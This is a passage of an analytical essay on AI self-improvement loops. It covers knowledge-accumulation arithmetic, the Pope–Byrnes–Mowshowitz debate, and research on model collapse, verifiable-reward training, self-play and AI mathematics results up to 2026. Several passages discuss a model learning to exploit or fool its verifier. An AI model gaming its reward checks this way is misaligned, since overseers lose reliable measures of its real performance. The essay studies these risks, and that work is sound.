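When the stock of knowledge is small, each generation discovers more than it loses, so the stock grows. Losses grow with it until they equal new discoveries, which happens when the stock reaches *c*/(1 − *f*). With *c* = 10, this ceiling is 20 if each generation keeps half of what it inherits, 100 if it keeps 90%, and 1,000 if it keeps 99%. Improving retention from 90% to 99% therefore raises the ceiling tenfold, even though the rate of discovery stays the same. Ngo's calculation about chains of copying similarly divides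 by 1 − *p*, which is why small improvements in reliability matter so much in both cases.

A society or system that discovers a constant 10 units per generation and loses even a small fraction of its stock each generation will level off, however good its copying is. A thousand times as many agents making separate discoveries would raise *c*, and with it the ceiling, a thousandfold. That could have huge practical consequences, but growth would still stop at the higher ceiling.

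The ceiling disappears if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. Suppose that, besides the fixed amount, each generation discovers an amount equal to a fraction *g* of what it inherited. Algebra lets someone find calculus, and a microscope lets someone find bacteria. The rule becomes:

knowledge next generation = (*f* + *g*) × knowledge now + *c*

If *f* + *g* is below 1, the stock still levels off, at *c*/(1 − *f* − *g*). If the sum is 1, the stock grows by the same amount every generation, and above 1 it grows exponentially. In the table, the stock of knowledge starts at zero and *c* = 10.

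| *f* + *g* | After 5 generations | After 50 generations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 41 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 45 | 185 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 49 | 395 | 1,000 |
| 1.00 | 50 | 500 | none |
| 1.05 | 55 | 2,093 | none |

Jacob Cannell, who took Pope's side against Kulveit, argued that civilisation had to pass a critical point at which people transmitted enough new information to make up for what was lost when people died. He thought symbolic language had made this possible. The model shows that such a critical point can exist, but not that language carried humans past it. Pope's and Kulveit's accounts both fit the model too. If a channel can never carry more than a certain amount, a generation can never know more than that amount plus its own discoveries, which gives Pope's fixed advantage. Widening the channel removes this limit. Kulveit's unidentified change would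 be a rise in *g*, meaning that people started to get more out of what they already received.

Growth can be slow just above the critical point. At *f* + *g* = 1.01, the stock eventually grows by 1% per generation and takes about 70 generations to double. With human generations of 20 years, doubling takes 1,400 years. For an AI system, it would take ten weeks if a generation were a day of work that ended in a revised set of notes, and 35 years if a generation were a new model every six months. How sudden a takeoff looks therefore depends on how long a generation is and how far *f* + *g* exceeds 1.

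The two fractions will not stay constant in practice. The homing pigeons ran out of improvements once their route could hardly get shorter. A research field can also use up its easy discoveries, so that *g* falls as knowledge grows. But *g* can also rise for a while, for example when better tools feed a larger population, which then invents more tools. The model also counts only useful knowledge and doesn't explain how anyone identifies it. A system that copied every file perfectly and never removed a mistake would keep its errors and build on them.

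### How a model could train on its best work

In a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Pope described how an AI system might improve by judging its own outputs. A developer trains a model, *M*, on some data, *D*. The model's outputs cover roughly the same range of ability as the data, some good and some bad. The developer also needs a verifier, *C*, which can be another model, a human judge, or a program that runs the model's code and scores the result.

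The developer samples many outputs from *M* and keeps those that the verifier, *C*, scores highly. Training on this new dataset, *D′*, produces a new model, *M′*. If *C* scored the outputs accurately, *M′* does routinely what *M* did only in its best attempts. Some of the attempts by *M′* will also be better than its average, so the developer can repeat the procedure. If *C* was itself an adapted version of *M*, the developer can build a better verifier, *C′*, from *M′*, and the model and verifier may improve together.

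Pope thinks this works as long as the verifier's scores reflect real differences in ability. In most fields, he expects that high scores will eventually stop indicating good work, and further rounds will then bring no benefit. Chess is an extreme exception because the rules always determine who won. Even in chess, a poor strategy can look good against a worse opponent, so developers test each version against a range of opponents, mostly its own earlier versions. Mathematical proofs are another exception because a program can check them. But there is no quick and reliable way to find out which of two scientific theories, engineering designs or military strategies is better, and Pope remarks that the world would look extremely different if there were.

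Pope and Mowshowitz differed on how good a verifier has to be. Pope had earlier written that a system must be better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. Mowshowitz thought it was enough to be able to tell them apart at all. A simple calculation supports Mowshowitz, provided that the verifier's mistakes are random. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier is only 1.5 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one. Suppose too that each new model reproduces the mix of answers it trained on. Each round then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, and after six rounds more than half of the answers are correct.

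Real mistakes are seldom random. Suppose a different model gives 100 answers, of which 10 are correct, 5 are wrong but persuasive, and 85 are obviously wrong. The verifier rejects every obvious error, accepts all 5 persuasive answers, and accepts 8 of the 10 correct ones because the other two are hard to follow. After one round, 62% of the answers are correct, up from 10%. In later rounds, the verifier still accepts every persuasive error but only 80% of the correct answers, so the share of correct answers falls to 56%, then to 51%, and to about 18% after ten rounds. The share that the verifier accepts rises in every round, so a developer who watched only the verifier's scores would think the model was still improving.

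Mowshowitz's reply to Pope's comment raised the same danger. He pointed out that the procedure produces a model good at satisfying *C*. The new model can inherit the verifier's flaws and learn to exploit them, and he thought later rounds were more likely to worsen the damage than repair it. In his view, the outcome depends on whether *M′* helps create a *C′* good enough for the next step and whether everything else that matters, including alignment, survives each transition. He thought the procedure would be safe only if the verifier could withstand a model that was in effect trying to fool it, which he expected only in rare fields such as chess.

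Some verifiers don't need to improve. The rules of chess never change, and games played under them still rank players correctly at any level of skill. The procedure is limited by how far a verifier stays accurate as the work it judges gets better. A teacher who can tell good school essays from bad ones may be no help in choosing between two new theories of physics. So in Pope's description, a loop with an exact check can improve a long way before it reaches a limit. For other loops, Pope leaves open whether anything can improve the verifier.

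### Discernment

Byrnes thinks human judges improve, often without any outside authority to correct them. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with paper and pens. They come out knowing more mathematics, and they keep that knowledge, even though they received no new data. People also built mathematics over many centuries before anyone had a program that could check a proof.

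Byrnes calls the ability behind this "discernment", which means judging, without an outside check, whether an idea is plausible and fits what is known. To show how it differs from quick thinking, he gives the example of Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt the foundations of much of modern mathematics but described himself as clumsy beside colleagues who picked up new ideas easily. Drawing on a series of posts by a mathematician who writes as JonahS, Byrnes says Grothendieck's great strength was a sense of which concepts were right. A person with that sense can stay dissatisfied with a confused explanation for a long time and recognise a better one when it comes.

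Byrnes's main disagreement with Pope's procedure is that discernment can also improve with practice. People who spend years thinking about mathematics become better judges of which ideas are plausible and important. In Pope's notation, *C* improves along with *M*, even though nobody supplies the correct answers. Pope had allowed that the new model could be used to build a better verifier, but he expected the process to stall in most fields anyway. Byrnes thinks Pope underestimated how far people have taken the process.

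A learning loop could correct some of its mistakes by finding contradictions. If a mathematician calculates the same quantity by two methods and gets different results, at least one method contains a mistake. Finding it also teaches the mathematician what that kind of mistake looks like, which helps in judging the next calculation. But contradictions can't reveal a false belief that is consistent with everything else a person believes.

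The locked building thought experiment works best for mathematics, because any competent colleague can check a proof step by step without a computer. The mathematicians also arrive with years of schooling in which teachers and textbooks corrected them. Generals or economists locked in the same building might become more confident without becoming more accurate. Byrnes considers a similar objection from an imaginary cynic, who says that fields such as moral philosophy, economics and military strategy have no ready source of truth and have made no appreciable progress in fifty years. The cynic adds that armies do give up old strategies when technology changes, but only after catastrophic failures. Byrnes grants that there is some truth in the objection but thinks it is much too strong.

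### Generation, selection and accumulation

He also argues that a loop could take off with either kind of judgement. Open-ended progress requires generating ideas, selecting the better ones, and accumulating gains by building on them. Natural selection does this with genes, and a scientific community does it with theories. Selection can rely on new outside evidence, on discernment, or on both. Evolution uses only outside evidence, which is whether an animal survives and reproduces, so it needs a huge amount of trial and error. Mathematicians without proof-checking software rely on discernment, and most human research mixes the two.

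Byrnes agrees with Pope that language models, like people, take in and pass on ideas at a high rate, but he thinks a jump may still be ahead because the models don't yet select and accumulate ideas. An AI that absorbs and produces ideas without selecting them is useful as long as people do the selecting. He expects nonsense to multiply if they don't, and cites the misleading AI-generated images that had begun to fill search results. He thinks an AI, or a group of AIs, with all these abilities could go arbitrarily far beyond human knowledge, much as people today know far more than anyone did in ancient Egypt.

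Pope and Byrnes also disagree about how much new data an AI would need. One of the fast routes Pope allows is an AI that rapidly gathers and analyses biological measurements. Byrnes takes this to imply that one could track the AI's progress by counting its new datasets and training runs, which he calls nonsense. He argues that researchers need discernment as well as evidence, because they rely on hunches and theories to decide which experiments are worth doing and to make sense of the results. In any science, he notes, some researchers have made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. Often they don't need new measurements because the data is already in published papers that no one has analysed well, which he says happens all the time in his own work on neuroscience.

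This weakens Pope's case that an AI's gains would have to wait for matching new data, but it does not remove the need for experiments. Better judgement can reduce the number of trials needed to find a drug that works in people, but some trials would still be necessary. If experiments take months, each generation in fields that depend on them must take at least that long. Discernment would raise what each generation gains, which can be the difference between a loop that levels off and one that keeps growing, though Byrnes does not measure the size of this effect.

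Byrnes agreed that the AI models of early 2025, when he was writing, had some discernment. A chatbot could give a decent answer when asked whether an idea was plausible, and the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o1 often included moments where it dropped one explanation for a software error in favour of another. But he claimed that publicly available models did not have generation, selection and accumulation together "to any significant degree". The corrections o1 made lasted only as long as its context window. Training could make such corrections permanent, but Byrnes thought it was still partly tied to existing human knowledge.

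He limited this claim to the models then on public release, and he mentions a suggestion that OpenAI's unreleased models were already beginning to combine the ingredients. On his account, the missing piece was a connection between judgement and lasting memory. That is an engineering problem, and it could be solved much sooner than a complete absence of judgement.

### A threshold of understanding

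If better judgement helps a learner get more from existing evidence, an AI whose judgement improved might suddenly learn much more from text it had already read. A commenter on Pope's original post called this possibility a "culture overhang". The commenter mostly accepted Pope's account of human history but doubted that AI had already received the full benefit of culture. When early humans became able to use accumulated knowledge, they had little of it. An AI that gained a similar ability would have most of the internet, so it might benefit more than they did.

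The commenter thought "culture" might be the wrong word for what lies beyond the proposed threshold. Much of traditional culture, such as the treatment of bitter manioc, works without anyone understanding it, whereas science needs at least some people who understand what they are doing. A learner crosses the threshold when it understands the world well enough to plan its own learning, choose good material, and build one insight on another without the results getting worse. The commenter argued that some people learn with such a plan while others just absorb what is around them, and that a small initial difference can become very large. For example, suppose two children score 100% and 95% on a test at the age of ten or eleven. The first may read more and better books each year, and by the end of university may have expertise in several subjects and match or surpass the second child even in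 that child's specialities.

The commenter imagines making many computer copies of their mind at age twelve and giving the copies 1,000 subjective years to study the whole internet. The copies would probably produce nothing useful to the world. Copies made at nineteen might also fail, but they would have some chance of being extremely useful, because they might divide the work sensibly and change their plans when these failed. A gradual improvement in the ability to learn could therefore lead to a sudden jump in what long study produces.

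The model of retention and discovery behaves the same way near its critical point. A small change from 0.99 to 1.01 determines whether the stock stops growing at 1,000 or never stops, but the difference takes many generations to appear. The commenter's sudden jump also requires the better judgement to apply at once to everything the system has read. That is not automatic for a model with fixed weights. It would have to reread the material, or its developer would have to retrain it on a better selection.

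Another participant replied that awareness of scientific reasoning was unlikely to be the decisive threshold. Moderately able people who understand the scientific method and try to use it seem to do so quite well, at least when bias doesn't interfere. Exceptionally able people still easily outperform them in fields such as pure mathematics, and greater awareness of how to reason doesn't explain the gap. The participant found it more plausible that an AI could cross a threshold by working out which of its training data was subtly wrong. But if developers already use earlier models to filter or write the training data for later ones, as the participant expected, the gain should come gradually.

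That reply is a strong argument against a single overnight jump from better data but a weaker one against the overhang itself, because a filter can only remove what the filtering model recognises as poor. Earlier models would have captured the easy gains and left those that take better judgement to find. Nobody in the exchange offered a way to measure how large the remaining gains are. That would take something like having two models of different ability study the same fixed collection of text for the same time, to see whether the abler one discovered disproportionately more.

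### Telling growth from a high ceiling

An experiment can look for compounding directly, but a few rising scores are not enough to show it. After five generations in the table, a loop that will stop at 200 has reached 45, and one that will never stop has reached 55. Measurement error could easily hide that difference. The ratio of each gain to the one before is more informative. In the model it equals *f* + *g*, so gains of 10, 9 and 8.1 point to a ceiling, while gains of 10, 10.5 and 11 do not. The ratio can mislead when the test has a maximum score, because a system that already answers 95% of the questions can't gain another 10 points however much it is learning.

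The experiment also needs a comparison group. The pigeon researchers needed control birds to know that replacing the experienced birds mattered. For an AI system, the comparison is a system that uses as much computing power but inherits nothing. If it does as well, the gains came from extra computing. If the inheriting system does better by the same margin in every generation, it has Pope's fixed advantage. Only a widening margin suggests that inherited knowledge is helping to produce more knowledge.

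Human help can also be mistaken for compounding. In the model, *c* may stand for new problems, corrections or data that people supply in each round. If *f* + *g* is 0.9 and they stop, the stock shrinks by a tenth per generation. The most direct test is to remove the human help and see whether the stock keeps growing, as it would in a loop that sustains itself. The final judgement of quality should come from a check that the loop did not use to select its outputs. In the example of the persuasive errors, the verifier's scores kept rising after the first round while the answers got worse.

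## Experiments in which models train on their own outputs

In the simplest version of this loop, which has no verifier, a developer trains a model on text that people wrote, has it write new text, trains the next model on that, and repeats. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues ran this experiment in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They started with a small language model of 125 million weights and a collection of Wikipedia articles, and trained each later version on text from the version before. The writing deteriorated, an effect the researchers called model collapse. Given the opening of a passage on medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

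When models train on their own outputs, rare material disappears first. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) describes the main finding as the disappearance of the "tail" of the original data, meaning the unusual cases. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model that reproduces it at that rate writes 1,000 documents. There is a 37% chance that none contains the fact. If none does, the next model never sees it, and no later model can recover it. *Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes this early loss from a later stage in which the output no longer resembles the original data at all.

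Developers usually keep their original data, however, and this can prevent collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compared replacing the earlier data with each generation's output against adding that output to a growing collection that still included the original data. Models tended toward collapse when the data were replaced and avoided it when the data accumulated, across a range of model sizes and designs. A simple case with linear models shows why. If each model learns only from the last one's output, the error from random noise grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, each generation adds less error than the one before, in the pattern 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error.

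Later work has mostly supported this result and added conditions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when training uses only synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps the process stable. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses data that follow a bell curve and finds that larger samples can't prevent collapse when synthetic data fully replace real data, but that keeping even 1% of real data changes the outcome.

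A theoretical result described in *Context Collapse*, that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress, seems to contradict this. The conflict is partly due to differing definitions of collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that definitions vary, and counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data, so a collapsed model can still be better than its predecessor. The 0.1% result likewise concerns a limit on how much extra data can help, rather than a decline from each generation to the next.

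Keeping the original data only preserves what a model has already learned. In the model of retention and discovery, this keeps *f* close to 1 but adds nothing to *g*. Unselected outputs carry no information about which attempts were better, so any gain has to come from selection.

### Selecting answers that a program can check

OpenAI's o1, introduced in September 2024, showed how much selection could improve a general-purpose language model. On the AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems in a single attempt, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason before answering, but it did not publish the details of its method. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1*, and other groups could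 then repeat and test it.

The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, started from a pretrained model and used no human-written solutions in the reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, each with a chain of reasoning and a final answer in a fixed format. A program checked each answer against the known one or, for coding problems, tested the code. The algorithm then scored each attempt by subtracting the average reward for the 16 from its own reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts were correct, each correct one scored about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusted the weights to favour the high-scoring attempts, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. The updated model then wrote new attempts.

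During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its chains of reasoning grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps, although the reward depended only on the answer and its format.

DeepSeek ran the loop once more to make R1 itself. After a round of reinforcement learning, it had the model write solutions to many problems, kept about 600,000 good ones, added some 200,000 examples from other areas such as writing, and retrained the original pretrained model on the whole set. It also trained smaller models on this set. One with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the AIME, while the same small model scored only 47.0% when trained directly with reinforcement learning instead.

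These results changed the discussion because Pope had treated chess and formal proof as exceptions. An easy check on final answers was enough to train reasoning models in broad habits of reasoning across much of mathematics and programming. A developer running short of human text could now use problems and verifiers instead.

If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, or all succeed, every attempt's score equals the group's average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Progress therefore depends on a supply of problems that the model solves some of the time. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network to judge R1-Zero's reasoning, because a model trained this way may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

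### What a small error rate does on hard problems

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 10% of the time, 1,000 attempts contain 100 correct answers and 900 wrong ones. The verifier accepts all 100 correct answers and 45 wrong ones, so about 69% of the accepted answers are correct. On harder problems, where the model is right 1% of the time, the verifier accepts 10 correct answers and about 50 wrong ones, so about 17% of the accepted answers are correct. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 2% of them are correct.

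The verifier is the same in all three cases. A loop that moves on to harder problems as it improves therefore needs a verifier that gets stricter. To keep 69% of the accepted answers correct when the success rate falls from 10% to 1%, the share of wrong answers that pass has to drop from 5% to below 0.5%.

Further rounds of training on the same problems can repair the damage from a verifier's mistakes if those mistakes are random, but not if the verifier accepts the same persuasive errors every time.

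### New abilities or more reliable ones?

A model can get better at a test because it has learned to do something new, or because it now does reliably what it used to do occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers usually give a model many attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once. A model that solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* of solving it within *k* attempts, which is about 99% when *p* is 2% and *k* is 256.

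Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to several families of models before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did much better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. On a set of university-level science problems called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Training had made good reasoning more frequent but had often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. Six versions of the reinforcement learning algorithm performed about equally well. Distillation from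 a stronger model did add new patterns of reasoning, which fits DeepSeek's experience with its small models.

An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of 90 problems in a set of 100. After training, it has a 90% chance per attempt on 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves about 2 problems and the trained model solves about 54. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 89 and the trained model solves 60.

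Some of the measured gains may not come from learning from correct answers. Rulin Shao and colleagues, in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), trained a mathematical model from Alibaba's Qwen family with random rewards. Its score on a standard set of problems still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were based on correct answers. Models from two other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Training seems to have brought out habits that the Qwen model already had, so an experiment on one model family without a random-reward control is weak evidence of how much the verifier contributed.

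Other researchers questioned both Yue and colleagues' measurements and the length of training. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model they studied stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems even with very many attempts. Yue and colleagues had partly anticipated this concern. They read the base models' reasoning on the hardest problems and usually found at least one sound solution.

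Nvidia researchers argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the original had failed in every attempt. The range of problems the model could solve widened most where the original was weakest. On some mathematics tests, the range hardly widened or even shrank.

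The cleanest evidence of a new ability comes from an artificial task. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, with meaningless names it could not have seen in pretraining. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations. The model could then handle longer combinations than any in its training, which it could not do after ordinary training on correct solutions to the same problems. The dispute continued in June 2026 with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose title contradicts Yue and colleagues.

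Yue and colleagues are probably right about the fairly short training runs they examined, but the replies show that their result does not always hold. For a learning loop, the distinction between reliability and ability also matters less than it seems. A model that gets each step of an argument right 95% of the time completes a 50-step argument about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. A model that becomes more reliable on short problems can therefore solve longer ones and learn from them. The narrowing is the more serious finding, because less varied attempts leave the next round less to select from.

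### Systems that write their own problems

Since the method needs problems of suitable difficulty, several groups have had models invent them. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues trained a single model both to propose small programming tasks and to solve them. In some tasks, the model had to predict a program's output from a given input. In others, it had to find an input that would produce a given output. The computer checked each answer by running the program. The model received the most reward for proposing tasks that it solved only rarely, and none for proposing tasks that it always or never solved.

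The system used no outside problems, but its average score on mathematics and programming tests rose by 10.2 percentage points for a model with 7 billion weights and by 13.2 for one with 14 billion. Mathematics scores improved even though the training tasks were all about code. Training was continuous, with no separate rounds.

*R-Zero* (2025), by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, removed the outside check as well. Two copies of a model took the roles of challenger and solver. The challenger received the highest reward for questions on which the solver's repeated answers agreed about half the time. The solver then trained with its most common answer to each question treated as correct. For a model with 8 billion weights, the average score in mathematics rose from 49.2 to 53.4 in the first round, 53.8 in the second and 54.7 in the third. More than three-quarters of the gain came in the first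 round. Over those rounds, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%, as the questions got harder. This is the pattern in the verifier arithmetic, except that the verifier here is the model's own majority answer, so its mistakes are unlikely to be random.

In December 2025, some of the same researchers reported in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* that systems of this kind often level off quickly or get worse. To counter this, they put human input back into the loop by giving the challenger human-written examples, between 1% and 5% of a larger dataset, and they ordered the questions by difficulty. On the 8-billion-weight model, this method beat R-Zero by about 3 points in mathematics.

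*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses an even more cautious design. At each step, its system generates many candidate instructions, selects a fixed number, and has a strong, verified labeller answer them. It then adds these examples to all the earlier data and retrains the original base model instead of the latest one. Errors in one generation's weights therefore can't pass directly to the next, and the original verified data stays in the training set. But the labeller brings in ability from outside the loop, so any gain could be a form of distillation.

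R-Zero's three rounds of training look more like the homing pigeons' limited improvement than open-ended growth, at least for models with a few billion weights. But small models may be a poor guide to larger ones, which start with more knowledge and evaluate their own answers more accurately.

### Carrying gains into fields without a verifier

Most valuable work has no answer key, so the loop would matter much more if skill at checkable problems carried over to other work. In OpenAI's own comparison, human raters preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics gained little elsewhere. They then trained a model with 14 billion weights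 in two ways, using only mathematics. Reinforcement learning improved it in other fields too, while training on worked solutions often made it lose general skills. The training method therefore affects whether gains spread, though the other fields in such studies mostly have scored tests too.

A model can also judge its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta tested this on ordinary requests such as drafting and advice. Their 70-billion-weight model wrote several answers to each request, graded them, and trained on its own preferences. Over three versions, the share of comparisons it won against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% to 20.4%. Its grading also improved slightly, with agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers rising from 78.7% to 81.7%. This is a small measured example of the joint improvement in writing and judging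 that Byrnes expected.

This result may overstate the improvement. The contest's judge was another language model, and such judges tend to favor longer answers. The answers more than doubled in length over the three versions. A follow-up in the same year, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, said that the original method soon levels off because it trains the model to write better but not to judge better. The follow-up added a step in which the model also judged its own judgements, and reported gains over four rounds.

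Developers can also break a vague standard into parts. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues had a language model turn expert reference answers to medical and scientific questions into lists of specific criteria, and a second model graded each attempt against them. This worked better than asking for a single overall mark. Because the criteria come from experts' answers, such a rubric can bring a model closer to expert practice, but it gives little help in recognising an answer better than the experts' own.

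### Mathematics

Mathematics is the strongest case for the loop, because a proof assistant such as Lean can check an argument of any difficulty. The developers of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025, translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. The system tried to prove or disprove these statements and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. For the hardest problems, it generated variants and trained on those before returning to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three problems, including the hardest, after two to three days of computation on each.

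By late 2026, AI systems had moved from competition problems to open research questions. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an unreleased model, in 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of related problems. OpenAI estimated that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on roughly 9%.

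OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure on 29 November, though it may have repeated October's. The other results rest on written arguments, some of which OpenAI acknowledges may be flawed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors that may be serious. Verification is also uneven between fields. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 of the number theory manuscripts and found seven relevant and only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

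Errors turned up within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but the manuscripts had received very little checking. If the model had solved 200 of its 4,000 problems, and the selection process had let through all 200 correct solutions and 5% of the failures, then 190 of the 390 published results would be wrong. Nothing suggests that the real share is that high, but for the results without Lean proofs, people will have to establish it paper by paper.

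Human checking may be slow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one mathematician says that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown away the paper on one of his favourite problems as unintelligible. A machine check can be much faster. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean code. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations from the Lean community certified it the next day, although no human yet fully understood it.

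Even Lean verifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. A person or a model has to translate the original question into that statement, and if the translation is wrong, Lean can accept a valid proof of a different claim. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' AI agents attempt open problems and Lean checks their proofs. The site lists separately the cases in which agents correctly proved wrongly stated problems. The Lean code can also fail to match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The team's leader thinks the code probably does solve the problem.

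This risk is small for simple statements. One of the October results shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region, where earlier methods could rule them out only in a thin sliver. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's mathematical library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a mistake in translation. The risk is larger where experts disagree about what would count as a solution. OpenAI said in October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. A committee of five physicists checked the formal statement and said they were satisfied with it, but in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* the mathematician Peter Woit rejects the claim that the result settles half of the official prize problem.

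Some papers in the October collection also build on others, which is close to accumulation. Four cite the collection's result on the zeta function. Another claims to settle whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, and it depends on two other new results from the collection, neither of which had been confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. The withdrawn papers show the risk of relying on unconfirmed results.

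People have also begun to build on the results. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that a proof in the collection had removed technical difficulties from his work, although he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relays his remarks from the Financial Times.

It's less clear who chose the questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed some of them itself, because they were so specific or so contrary to expert opinion. It also reports that OpenAI did not answer a magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model was already doing part of the challenger's job in R-Zero, and many of the answers had an exact verifier. OpenAI also told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math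 problems*, Sutherland says that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model.

The manuscripts show that an AI system can add to mathematical knowledge, and Lean can identify many of the additions without human judgement. But the manuscripts don't show that these additions made the system better at mathematics. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says they came from an evaluation of what the model could already do. To find out whether the additions improve later models, a developer would have to train one successor on the verified proofs and another without them, with equal computing power, and see whether the first one's lead on new problems widened over later generations.

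## Tests of memory and of learning after deployment

A developer can collect verified proofs and train its next model on them. An agent working inside a company also discovers things worth keeping, but they turn up one at a time, rarely come with a proof, and may not matter to anyone else. The agent can keep them in its context window, in persistent memory or in its weights, and each has different limits.

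### Context window, notes and weights

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, describes writing an essay with a language model. Its first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them and showed it his versions. Its suggestions then became good, but when the session ended, the model lost everything it had learned about his style.

A window of 128,000 tokens (words or word fragments) holds roughly a 300-page book, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026. By then, several companies offered windows of one or two million tokens. But long windows use a lot of computer memory. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, reports that each token in the window of Llama 3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, takes up 320 kilobytes. The weights take up 140 gigabytes,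 so a window of about 430,000 tokens would need as much memory as the weights.

Some people hope that a context window could eventually hold an employee's first six months on the job. Patel estimates that an hour of video takes about a million tokens. Six months is about 1,000 working hours, so a video record would take about a billion tokens, or 320 terabytes of memory at Llama 3's rate per token. Newer designs compress the window, and text takes far less space than video, but a text record leaves out whatever nobody wrote down.

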